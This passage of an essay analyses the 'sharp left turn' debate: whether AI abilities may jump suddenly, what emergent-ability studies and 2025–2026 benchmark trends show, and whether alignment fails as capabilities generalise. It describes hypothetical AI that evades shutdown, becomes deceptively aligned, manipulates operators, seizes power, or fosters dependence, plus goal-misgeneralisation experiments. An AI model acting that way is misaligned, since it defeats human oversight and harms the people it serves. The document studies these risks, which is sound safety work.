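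An overhang is more likely if the lack of one thing limits many abilities. If a lack of experiments limits an AI's skill at chemistry and a lack of memory limits its skill at persuasion, adding memory won't do much for its chemistry.

### Byrnes's three ingredients

Byrnes thinks the decisive change would come when AI systems can generate ideas, select the good ones and accumulate them, so that each success becomes the basis for the next attempt. Evolution does this with genes, and scientists do it with theories. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data.

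AI can already teach itself where something outside the system checks its answers. The program AlphaZero could learn chess by playing against itself indefinitely because a simulator determined who won each game. In mathematics, software called a proof assistant can check whether a formal proof is correct. But there is no such checker for running a business or planning a military campaign. People have to use what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent, which can improve with practice.

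He thinks the objection that people make little progress in fields without a checker has some truth but is greatly overstated. He also rejects Pope's suggestion that the need for new experimental data would limit how quickly an AI could advance. Some scientists have learned far more than their colleagues from the same amount of measurement, because they had better ideas about what to measure and what the results meant. In his own field, neuroscience, the data someone needs is often in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

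In his view, the models of 2025 fell short mainly because their corrections didn't accumulate. They could generate ideas and often identify bad ones, but a model may correct a mistake in one conversation and repeat it in the next. A person who notices a mistake can stop believing it for good, and a scientific community can remove it from textbooks.

Notes could fill part of this gap, but a model can remember an attempt without learning from it. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced a test based on a complex board game to see whether models improve by trying again. The results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. That is still consistent with Byrnes's picture of a large change to come, and people can watch for improvement on this test.

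Byrnes expects the change to take a couple of years instead of a single training run. If he is right, claim 1b, the discrete jump, is false in its strictest form. Abilities could still generalise far and rise together, as claims 1 and 1a require. Two years also isn't long to solve a problem that people have hardly begun to work on.

A common argument for a gradual rise in capability is that further improvement requires huge increases in computation. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the computation needed for training grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. Doubling accuracy would then take about a million times as much computation, so even enormous spending should bring only modest improvements. This is a good argument against a jump from bigger computers alone. It has less force against a jump from a new way of learning, since humans advanced enormously without bigger brains.

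### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have already argued at length about sudden jumps in language models' abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As model size increases, scores for such an ability stay at the level of random guessing and then rise sharply.

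"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On an exam covering 57 subjects, including law and history, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than chance, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

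In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 failed, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. A Google model with broadly the same design and 540 billion parameters later passed. A model's failure at one size can therefore be a poor predictor of how a larger model will perform.

The 57-subject exam gives some support to claim 1a, since a single rise in scale improved the average over many topics, but the list as a whole does not support it. Wei and colleagues saw abilities appear at amounts of training computation that varied by a factor of more than 20,000, from eight-digit addition with written working to the test of word meanings. The models and methods also differed, but the abilities hardly appeared all at once.

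In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps, and success at each step is independent of the others. A system that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
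|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 steps |

If a system must get 20 independent steps right to finish a task, raising its reliability on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from about one in eight to more than four in five. Someone who sees only whether tasks get finished will think the system has suddenly learned how to do them.

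Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Ability seemed to jump when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. They also gave the models many more questions, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions and appear to have no ability. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

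They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples. Over 92% of the claimed jumps there appeared under two marking schemes that give an answer either full credit or none. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks just by scoring them harshly enough.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models were getting better at predicting the right answers even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought marking was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too. LaMDA's jumps on these tests disappeared under a score that gives partial credit for the probability the model assigns to the right option.

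Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. Models' scores on two broad exams began to improve only after their prediction passed a certain level, and this threshold remained even when the scoring gave partial credit.

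Two more technical studies found thresholds that can't be explained by how tests are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that chance, as well as size, can decide whether a network acquires an ability. It compares networks that differ only in their random starting point. Their results at addition fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly, even on a continuous measure.

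Schaeffer and colleagues probably explain most of the famous examples of sudden new abilities as a product of how the tests are marked, though some real thresholds remain. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under all-or-nothing marking but improves smoothly under a finer measure. For the danger at issue here, all-or-nothing marking is often the right kind, because a system that can do all but one of the necessary steps may achieve nothing, like a burglar who can open only nine of a vault's ten locks. The finer measure is still useful because it may show that the system is close to mastering the last step.

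### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The 20-step calculation assumes that a system is equally reliable throughout a task and never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same simplification to show why small gains in reliability matter so much. For the length of task a system can complete to double four times, its reliability per step need only rise from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92% and 96%, so each doubling takes a smaller gain than the last.

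They then tested real models on a tedious task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total of the numbers. Nearly every model got the first turn right. But among models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake.

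The models also became less reliable as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100. It seemed to be continuing the pattern of errors in the record. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reasoned before answering.

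Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer immediately, while a version that reasoned first managed more than 100. This looks like a small capability overhang, since the model could already add and look up numbers but couldn't combine the operations. The task is far removed from physics and bioengineering, but the result shows that a model can be unable to use abilities it already has because it lacks one habit, in this case reasoning before it answers.

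### The record in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI combines results from more than three dozen tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using at least four scores for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI, or about 15 if the line starts in April 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Models without this ability have improved by only six points a year. Training models to reason, the best recent example of a new training method, therefore more than doubled the speed of progress without causing a sudden jump in scores.

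Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). He had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, as companies put far more computation into training. Progress turned out perhaps 50% faster than before, but without very large jumps.

Greenblatt relied on a measure by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Greenblatt estimated that this "time horizon" doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run.

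By 2026, the test could no longer reliably measure the best models. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything higher. When a model can do nearly every task in a set, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

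The lower part of the METR scale is uneven as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model whose time horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold. A burst of progress on METR's graph may partly reflect a range in which longer tasks are barely harder.

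Scores on single tests have risen much less smoothly than the ECI. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Foundation's standard set-up. The same model scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI designed to manage its context. That 37-point gain, made without changing the network, is one of the clearest examples of better memory letting a model use ability it already had.

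Results were similar for the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, over six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

Robotics may be the most relevant case for generalisation. Hindustan Times reported that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. It improved even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. On a programming test, however, its score rose only from 56.3% to 69.9%. GPT-6 Astra shows the same unevenness. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 72.6% at operating a computer, only about seven points above an earlier model.

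### What a smooth index with steep tests implies

The steeply rising scores are evidence for claim 1, that capabilities generalise far, but some are better evidence than others. A model that gets better at controlling robots without specific training has carried over something it learned elsewhere. But developers could have used similar puzzles to prepare their models for a published test such as ARC-AGI-3, so a high score on it may partly reflect practice.

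The evidence is mixed on claim 1a, that abilities rise together. Epoch finds that its index predicts scores on individual tests well, which would be odd if each ability improved independently, but the match is loose. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra had the highest score ever in mathematics, 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Three points is about one fifth of a year's progress at the recent rate, so the leading models differ by subject, but not by much.

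Claim 1b fits the evidence worst. If many abilities had jumped together, the composite index should have jumped too, and it hasn't. The index does hide jumps in single abilities, because one test score can rise sharply while the others stay flat. Individual skills, including dangerous ones, are therefore likely to go from useless to excellent within months, even while AI as a whole improves steadily.

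All of this evidence comes from systems that, if Byrnes is right, can't yet accumulate what they learn. A straight-line extrapolation from them is weak evidence about systems that can. But anyone who makes this argument can't also cite the steeply rising scores as signs that the jump has begun.

High scores also don't mean that a model can do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra only recently, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

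Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that tests like METR's exaggerate progress, because a test that a computer can mark has to use tidy tasks with clear answers. He points to OpenAI's figures for real research work inside the company, where the length of task that its models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to forecasts that predict superintelligence by extending a trend, but it is less reassuring about a sudden jump in ability, because a model held back by the mess of real work might need only one or two more skills to cope with it.

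### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do AI research, progress might accelerate without any change in how a single system learns. Automated research could still cause a jump in capability across many domains, since these systems might discover the method needed for it sooner than people would.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure should be treated cautiously. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

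Neither measure shows how much faster the research is going. An assistant can write most of a company's code without doubling the company's output if the work still has to wait for experiments or good ideas. In September the evidence still showed no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

In November, METR reported on an investigation lasting several months, for which it had unusually deep access to Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI doing the research. Mowshowitz discusses the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

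The estimates range widely, from about 1.3 to three times the earlier rate. At the low end, a good year of human research could explain most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for a forecast. The result still surprised people who had studied the question. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% that year.

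The estimate also shows a weakness in public trend lines. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration becomes clear only after including models that Anthropic had kept for internal use. The 14 points a year on Epoch's index may therefore describe progress in publicly available models better than progress inside the laboratories.

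Doubling the pace of progress shortens every estimate that assumes the old pace, so a transition that Byrnes expects to take a couple of years would take about one. The doubling isn't a jump, though, and it doesn't make abilities rise together if they would otherwise have come separately.

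## Why capabilities might generalise further than alignment

Even slow progress in AI would be dangerous if each gain in ability weakened the good behaviour that developers had trained. Soares's theoretical argument gives a reason to expect this, whether or not abilities ever jump. It has four premises:

1. In every field, false beliefs and bad plans lead to bad results, which a learner can use to correct itself.
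2. Many different tasks therefore teach the same general skills.
3. No comparable feedback corrects a goal that fits the training cases but isn't the one the developers intended.
4. As a system becomes more capable, instrumental convergence gives it more reason to get around the restraints that developers trained into it.

If all four are true, a system's capabilities will keep working in situations unlike its training, while its alignment will fail there. Soares expects this by default, but he thinks researchers could find a way to keep a system aligned through the transition, or to align it afterwards.

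In his story about the fictional company OpenMind, premises 1 and 2 explain why the system keeps its lesson about wishful thinking, and premises 3 and 4 explain why it loses its lesson about shutdown.

### Skills that every task teaches

In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky writes: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Suppose OpenMind's system believes that a rope bridge in one of its games can hold any weight. Its carts fall into the river, its score drops, and training weakens the belief, even if nobody at OpenMind knows the belief exists.

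Soares compares the skills that result to arithmetic. People who pool and share out apples learn the same rules as people who do this with coins, because the same simple laws apply to both. He calls the shared skills an "attractor well", like a hollow where a ball released anywhere on the slopes rolls to the same place. OpenMind's games differ, but they all push the system towards accurate beliefs and workable plans. The system doesn't have to get far in that direction to become dangerous. Humans make plenty of errors in reasoning and can still do many things that chimpanzees can't.

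Even badly designed training can build these skills. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay by a researcher at Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes developers who want a model to memorise weather data but accidentally give it Spanish Wikipedia. The model learns less about the weather than they hoped, but it still learns a lot. A model that learns to fool its examiner also becomes cleverer if the examiner is hard to fool.

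A capable system can also repair its skills after training. In another of the essay's examples, a model has learned a false rule that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2. Later it writes a program to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, and the program works badly. Without help from its developers, the model traces the fault to a wrong logarithm and recalculates it without using the rule.

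Premise 1 is weakest in fields where results come late or are hard to interpret. A bad law, for example, may do harm for decades before anyone traces the harm to it. Premise 2 has exceptions too. Byrnes had heard that early reasoning models, which learned from problems with known answers, improved at new science problems but got slightly worse at poetry. This is hearsay, though it fits the uneven scores of later models. But Soares's argument doesn't require every skill to improve, since a system that is excellent at physics and bioengineering could threaten the world even if it wrote poetry badly.

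### Goals that nothing corrects

In Soares's picture, the system's goal is a "free parameter" of the attractor well, meaning it can take any value without changing the well's shape. For example, one OpenMind system's goal might be to finish each game as the operators asked, while another's might be only to see its score rise. Both need an accurate map of the game to do well, but no improvement to the map changes either system's goal.

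Yudkowsky adds that a mind could reflect on any of a great many goals and still keep it. A system that examined a mistaken belief would eventually find a failed prediction, but a goal doesn't predict anything, so the system could examine for just as long a goal its developers never intended and find nothing wrong.

The Goodfire essay contrasts the logarithm rule with a flaw in a model's values. Developers try to train a model to be nice, but the people who rate its answers sometimes reward flattery. The model ends up wanting to seem nice and, when it can, to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model might later notice the second desire and get rid of it, but only if something else it already wants gives it a reason to. It might equally decide that it doesn't care about niceness, or merge the two desires into something new.

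The essay considers the reply that a model might want to have whatever values its developers hoped to give it. Such a model would have a reason to correct itself. But the developers would first have to instil that desire and make it strong enough to outweigh the model's other desires.

The essay also gives a reason to expect flaws. A system with something like human empathy might stop during training to wonder whether doing ten million calculus problems in a row is a good use of its time. A system without such worries would keep doing the calculus and score slightly better, so training would favour it. The developers would see a system that was very good at calculus and no bad behaviour. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how often it happens, and developers who suspected it could change what they reward.

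The reviewer in *Sharp Left Turn* suggests that the wrong goal could also take over if different parts of a network serve slightly different goals. If one part is better at planning, each training step may shift the whole network a little towards that part and its goal.

### The case that alignment generalises further

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities. Byrnes, who also attributes the argument to Pope, summarises it as the claim that knowing what you want to happen is usually much easier than knowing how to make it happen. For example, Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is certainly against making one.

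If OpenMind can give its system human preferences at all, those preferences should cover actions far beyond the system's current abilities. The system can learn them from people's feedback and behaviour, which provide a lot of material. When it isn't sure what people would want, it can ask them or act cautiously.

Pope makes a related point about systems that teach themselves. He says such a system can improve at a task only if it is better at telling its good attempts from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then make many attempts, score them and train on the best. Even if he is right, a system can be very good at judging whether it has opened a lock without judging whether it should have.

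Pope also argues that training a system to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. By this reasoning, OpenMind's shutdown lessons should work in any situation that resembles its games, but Soares is worried about situations that don't. *Broadening the training set for alignment* points out that generalisation depends on how far outside the training data a situation lies and in what way, not just whether it lies outside. Small gains in ability may produce only slightly unfamiliar situations, but large gains change more at once, so Pope's principle gives less reason to expect the lessons to hold after them.

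A commenter on Byrnes's essay gave another reason for optimism. Evolution had to attach many human drives to simple sensations, such as a sweet taste, while developers can attach an AI's goals to concepts, which carry over to new situations much better. Ice cream can satisfy a craving for sweetness, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to be well nourished and knew what that meant.

These arguments show that a capable system will probably understand what people want. Soares would agree, but he doesn't think understanding makes a system care. He points out that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that doesn't mean chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence would be any more willing than enhanced squirrels to give up their hunger and eat only for the sake of their genes.

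Millidge's case therefore depends on whether the system really has a preference against plagues. If it does, that preference is useful in new situations. Soares doubts that training would produce it rather than a preference that merely looked the same during training.

### How much supervision each side assumes

Byrnes traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. Suppose OpenMind's system is running a shop and has a new idea for raising profits by getting customers into debt. If the staff review each new idea, they can reject this one, and the system learns something about what they want. This gives it the feedback that is missing according to premise 3. But if the system tries out a thousand ideas between reviews, it must rely on its existing goal in situations that nobody has judged.

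People used the language models of 2025 in the first way, and Byrnes thinks this is why many optimists are hopeful. He doesn't expect it to last once AI can accumulate discoveries by itself. He also thinks plans to have AI replace human researchers in solving alignment are contradictory, because a system able to do that would already be the dangerous kind.

Another hope is that a system will be inventive only about its task, finding new ways to design a protein, for example, without looking for new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor doomed. Soares is more pessimistic. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) describes their disagreement about AI that can produce original insights and challenge accepted theories. Karnofsky thinks developers might train such an AI without teaching it to pursue power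 before it reliably avoids dangerous actions. Soares sees a deep tension between making an AI this capable and making it avoid dangerous actions, though he doesn't think achieving both is necessarily impossible. As Byrnes reports Soares's reasoning, original research requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it wants. Byrnes isn't sure he believes this.

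He also doubts that obedience would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though a laboratory leak could be catastrophic, so an AI that simply followed human preferences might help with that research. An AI that tried to talk officials out of it would be relying on its own judgement rather than human preferences, so Millidge's argument wouldn't cover that AI.

Byrnes mentions an approach that wouldn't require predicting an AI's future values. Parents don't know what the next generation will choose, but they are generally happy to leave the world to it. Developers could likewise give AI systems social and moral drives similar to our own, and accept whatever the systems came to want after reflection. He doesn't think current training produces such drives by default.

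### How accurate a restraint has to be

Premise 4 concerns capable systems that have a reason to break a rule. Soares expects such a system to drop a trained habit, such as accepting shutdown, much as people drop mistaken habits of addition when they learn arithmetic.

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, criticises the version of this argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads the book as arguing that current methods will give AI a tangle of alien drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. On this reading, such an AI would most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligence would be able to get it.

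He finds it plausible but not certain that AI will have alien drives. Language models learn concepts such as honesty early on, from human writing, so training can build their motives out of those concepts. Natural selection could not do the same with the concept of genetic fitness.

Carlsmith mainly objects that the argument assumes an AI's motives have to be exactly right. He accepts this standard for what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one that remakes the universe as it sees fit and lets nobody stop it, because even a slightly wrong goal could lead to a terrible outcome if such an AI pursued it hard enough. But he thinks developers should build AI that follows instructions safely, and that this AI can have strange motives as long as it refuses to seize power in the situations it actually encounters.

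Carlsmith compares this with image-recognition software, which makes mistakes that no person would make. For instance, someone can doctor a picture of a gorilla so that the software labels it a school bus. But the software still recognises cats in most new photographs, including many unlike those in its training, so its concept of a cat works well enough even though it is very different from a person's.

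He then imagines two AIs. One cares about honesty, so it won't lie even to gain power. The other cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is dangerous only if those cases include chances to gain power by lying. Two honest people may also disagree about odd hypothetical lies, and we don't conclude from this that one of them is dishonest.

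This works best if honesty acts as a filter. An honest shopkeeper rules out lying and then chooses among the remaining ways to make a sale, rather than looking for the most honest sentence possible. Carlsmith suspects that filtering requires a less exact concept than maximising does, just as recognising a cat requires a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. He says people have argued that value is fragile, meaning that small errors in a long-term goal ruin the outcome, but he hasn't seen a similar argument that small errors in a restraint such as honesty lead to a grab for power.

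He concedes that filters can fail. An AI that pursues a distant goal may find a route that the filter doesn't block, such as taking power without lying. A large enough prize will outweigh a weak restraint, while too strong a restraint may make the AI too cautious to be useful. But he notes that an AI with thoroughly human ideas of honesty would have these problems too, so the problems don't show that alien motives are fatal.

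The book argues that at least one of an AI's many preferences will be open-ended, so more matter and energy will always satisfy it a little better. Carlsmith replies that a slight benefit isn't enough to make the AI seize power if doing so is difficult or the AI is averse to it. A person might like to have a bank's money, for example, and still not rob the bank.

### Replies to Carlsmith

The closest Yudkowsky and Soares come to answering Carlsmith's essay is in an online supplement to their book, which was published before the essay. They consider the objection that current AI is strange only in extreme cases, and reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations "radically unlike its training environment" because it would be more intelligent and have more options.

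Carlsmith thinks this could happen but doesn't have to. Developers could make a system more capable while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, test it at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. In a December 2025 talk, he compares this to getting to know a person well before giving them a high-stakes job. It would be foolish to give them a drug that raised their intelligence and changed their psychology on the day they started.

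When asked whether his view depended on how fast AI improves, he said that a very rapid rise would be scarier because developers would be dealing with a very different entity from the one they had tested. He acknowledges that his reply to the book is therefore strongest for AI of intermediate ability. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien superintelligences to refuse power, and wants researchers to use earlier systems to find an alternative.

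Another part of the supplement is about why intelligence usually makes a system incorrigible. Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, reprinted it and recalled that MIRI had tried hard to solve the problem, with help from some very smart people. Carlsmith gives their failure little weight and jokes about it in his talk. He thinks MIRI focused too narrowly on agents that maximise one fixed measure of success, when a corrigible AI may be more like a person who won't do certain things.

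Readers of Carlsmith's essay defended the book on other grounds. One argued that asking how behaviour generalises is the wrong way to think about very intelligent systems, because an AI that wants only reward will predictably behave well while people can control it and stop behaving well when they can't. Another expected trained restraints to form a shell around an AI whose planning still aimed at something else, and expected the AI to find ways through the shell as it got smarter.

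This second reader preferred to make keeping people in charge the goal of the planning itself. Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, holds a similar view. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with him, Harms would build an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no wishes of its own about the world. He believes that even good values would become distorted as an AI improved itself.

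Carlsmith also objects that some people treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but learn nothing from its good behaviour. He is right that if bad behaviour is evidence for this view, good behaviour must be some evidence against it. Soares can answer the objection because he said in advance that he expected AI to behave well before the sharp left turn. But someone who takes this position can't also cite a misbehaving chatbot as strong support for it.

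### The premise in dispute

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Both sides accept that systems learn useful skills from bad results, and they differ only somewhat over how widely those skills apply. Premise 4 depends on premise 3. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI some reason to avoid shutdown, but this reason overrides a restraint only if the restraint is too weak or doesn't cover the relevant situation. If something reliably found and repaired such faults, greater capability would be much less worrying.

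Premise 3 is too strong if read literally, because developers can correct a system's goals by training it further. Soares needs only the weaker claim that no correction will arrive in time once a system discovers new options faster than people can judge them. Millidge and Pope think a well-trained system would need little correction by then, while Byrnes thinks it would need a lot and might not get it. Carlsmith accepts that errors may remain but denies that they must appear where they would be catastrophic.

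We can't decide between them on theory alone, because the answer depends on how large the remaining errors are and how quickly the system moves away from anything people have checked. Premise 3 may also have an exception. If an AI even roughly wants people to stay in control, it has a reason to look for flaws in that desire and fix them. The researcher Paul Christiano calls this a "basin of corrigibility". It would be the kind of well that Soares says doesn't exist for alignment, but getting the system into it is difficult.

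### Carrying good goals through the transition

Krakovna and her colleagues examined a plan that would use instrumental convergence to protect alignment. An AI can pursue almost any goal better if its future self still has that goal, so a system with good goals should try to keep them. Developers would give a system good goals before the sharp left turn and rely on it to preserve them. The plan could succeed even if their tools for inspecting the system stopped working during the transition.

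The system needs situational awareness to think about protecting its goals. But if it gains this awareness while its goals are still bad, it may become deceptively aligned and protect those bad goals. So OpenMind would have to get the goals right before the system becomes situationally aware, and know that it had done so.

The system must also be able to reflect on its goals before its other abilities take off. If all these abilities arrive together, it will have no time to prepare. Krakovna and colleagues think some reflection will probably come earlier, since it is easier for a system to predict how its goals might change than to achieve those goals. A system that foresaw the danger might avoid the new ways of thinking that would cause the turn.

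Human values survived the invention of language and writing, which is an encouraging precedent, but people may have gone on caring about relationships and status because selection kept favouring those values, not because anyone deliberately preserved them. Another reason for hope is that better planning made people more goal-directed but left them with plenty of inconsistent wishes. An AI that stayed similarly inconsistent might not need perfect goals, whereas one that single-mindedly maximised something would need its goals to be almost exactly right.

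One critic objected that the plan guards against the wrong failure. A system may preserve its goals and still stop doing what people want, because doing what they want was never the best way to achieve those goals. Suppose OpenMind's system wants its operators to approve of its work. While it is weak, good work is the easiest way to win approval. Later it may find that it can manipulate the operators instead. Manipulation would serve the same goal, so preserving that goal would lead to the failure rather than prevent it.

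Krakovna answered that she counts extending a goal correctly to new situations as part of preserving it, and agreed that this is a significant challenge. She said a system that really wanted to help people would ask them what they meant when its understanding of the world changed. That is a good answer for a system whose goal is already close to the intended one, but the plan gives no independent way to produce such a system.

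Another participant hoped that an imperfect goal might improve as the system came to understand it. For example, a trading program built to make money could notice that its makers valued money only as a means of satisfying people's wishes, and try to satisfy those wishes instead. A critic replied that even a program that understood the difference would still have to choose between the money and the wishes, and all its training would have been about money.

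## What experiments show about how trained behaviour generalises

Researchers can test part of this dispute on existing systems by training a system to behave in a certain way, changing its situation, and seeing whether the behaviour carries over. Claim 2 is that alignment techniques will stop working when a system becomes much more capable, so the most informative experiments would make the system more capable as well as change its situation, but few experiments do both.

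### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The first demonstrations used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded the agents only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

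An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from better dodging of monsters and lava, so the 59% is weak evidence that the agent had partly learned to pursue the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game. Agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to that corner, even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a larger and larger region around the corner, but the agents kept using position as a guide until the region was quite large.

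In another maze, the agents learned to go to a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in the training had shown whether colour or shape mattered. A further game rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, as though collecting keys had become a goal in itself.

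In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues added a condition to the definition of goal misgeneralisation. The system must still be able to do what its developers intended, in the sense that a little further tuning would get it to do so. In their main example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent still followed it and collected repeated penalties, although it could see its own score. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck incurred almost no penalty, so the agent scored lower when it kept its skills than when it lost them.

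*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why making an agent more capable may not make it pursue better outcomes. An agent that plans ahead needs an understanding of how the world works and a way to judge which outcomes are good. If its way of judging outcomes is faulty, a better understanding of the world makes it better at reaching the wrong ones.

Language models make similar mistakes. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of algebra in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they then told it to work out 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

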